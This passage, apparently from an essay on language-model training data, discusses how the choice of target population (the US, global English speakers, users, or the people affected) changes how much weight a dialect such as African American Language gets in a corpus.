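A population target depends on a judgment about which population to use. The 13 per cent target came from the population of the United States. If the developer chose the world's English speakers instead, the same group of roughly 45 million people would make up about 3 per cent. The effective sample size would then be about 72,000 instead of 4,100, and there would be a strong case for giving Indian and Nigerian English a larger share.

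A company might prefer to match its users, whom it can at least count, but they are partly the people its product already serves well. If poor answers drive away half of the users who write in variety B, the next target for that variety will be about half as large, and the following version may serve its writers even worse.

Some people are affected by a system they never use. Suppose a housing association's staff use a chatbot to rank repair requests from tenants, and variety B is the everyday language of 10 per cent of the city, 5 per cent of the staff and 40 per cent of the tenants. If B makes up 1 per cent of the corpus, its weight would be 10, 5 or 40, depending on whether the developer matches its share of the city, the staff or the tenants. The tenants' share is the most defensible choice here because they have the most to lose from a misread request, but they are also the group the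 developer is least likely to have data on.

If nobody openly chooses the target distribution, whoever designs the evaluation chooses it. Albalak and colleagues adopt the common view that the best training set is the one closest to the model's evaluation data. By that standard, if a benchmark contains no AAL, the target share of AAL is zero. Albalak and colleagues also list a better understanding of the target distribution among the field's open problems.

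A community given 13 per cent of a corpus would still need a way to settle its own disagreements about which texts to include. When Deas and colleagues asked their three AAL-speaking annotators whether particular texts were appropriate for a language model to produce, the annotators' agreement was 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
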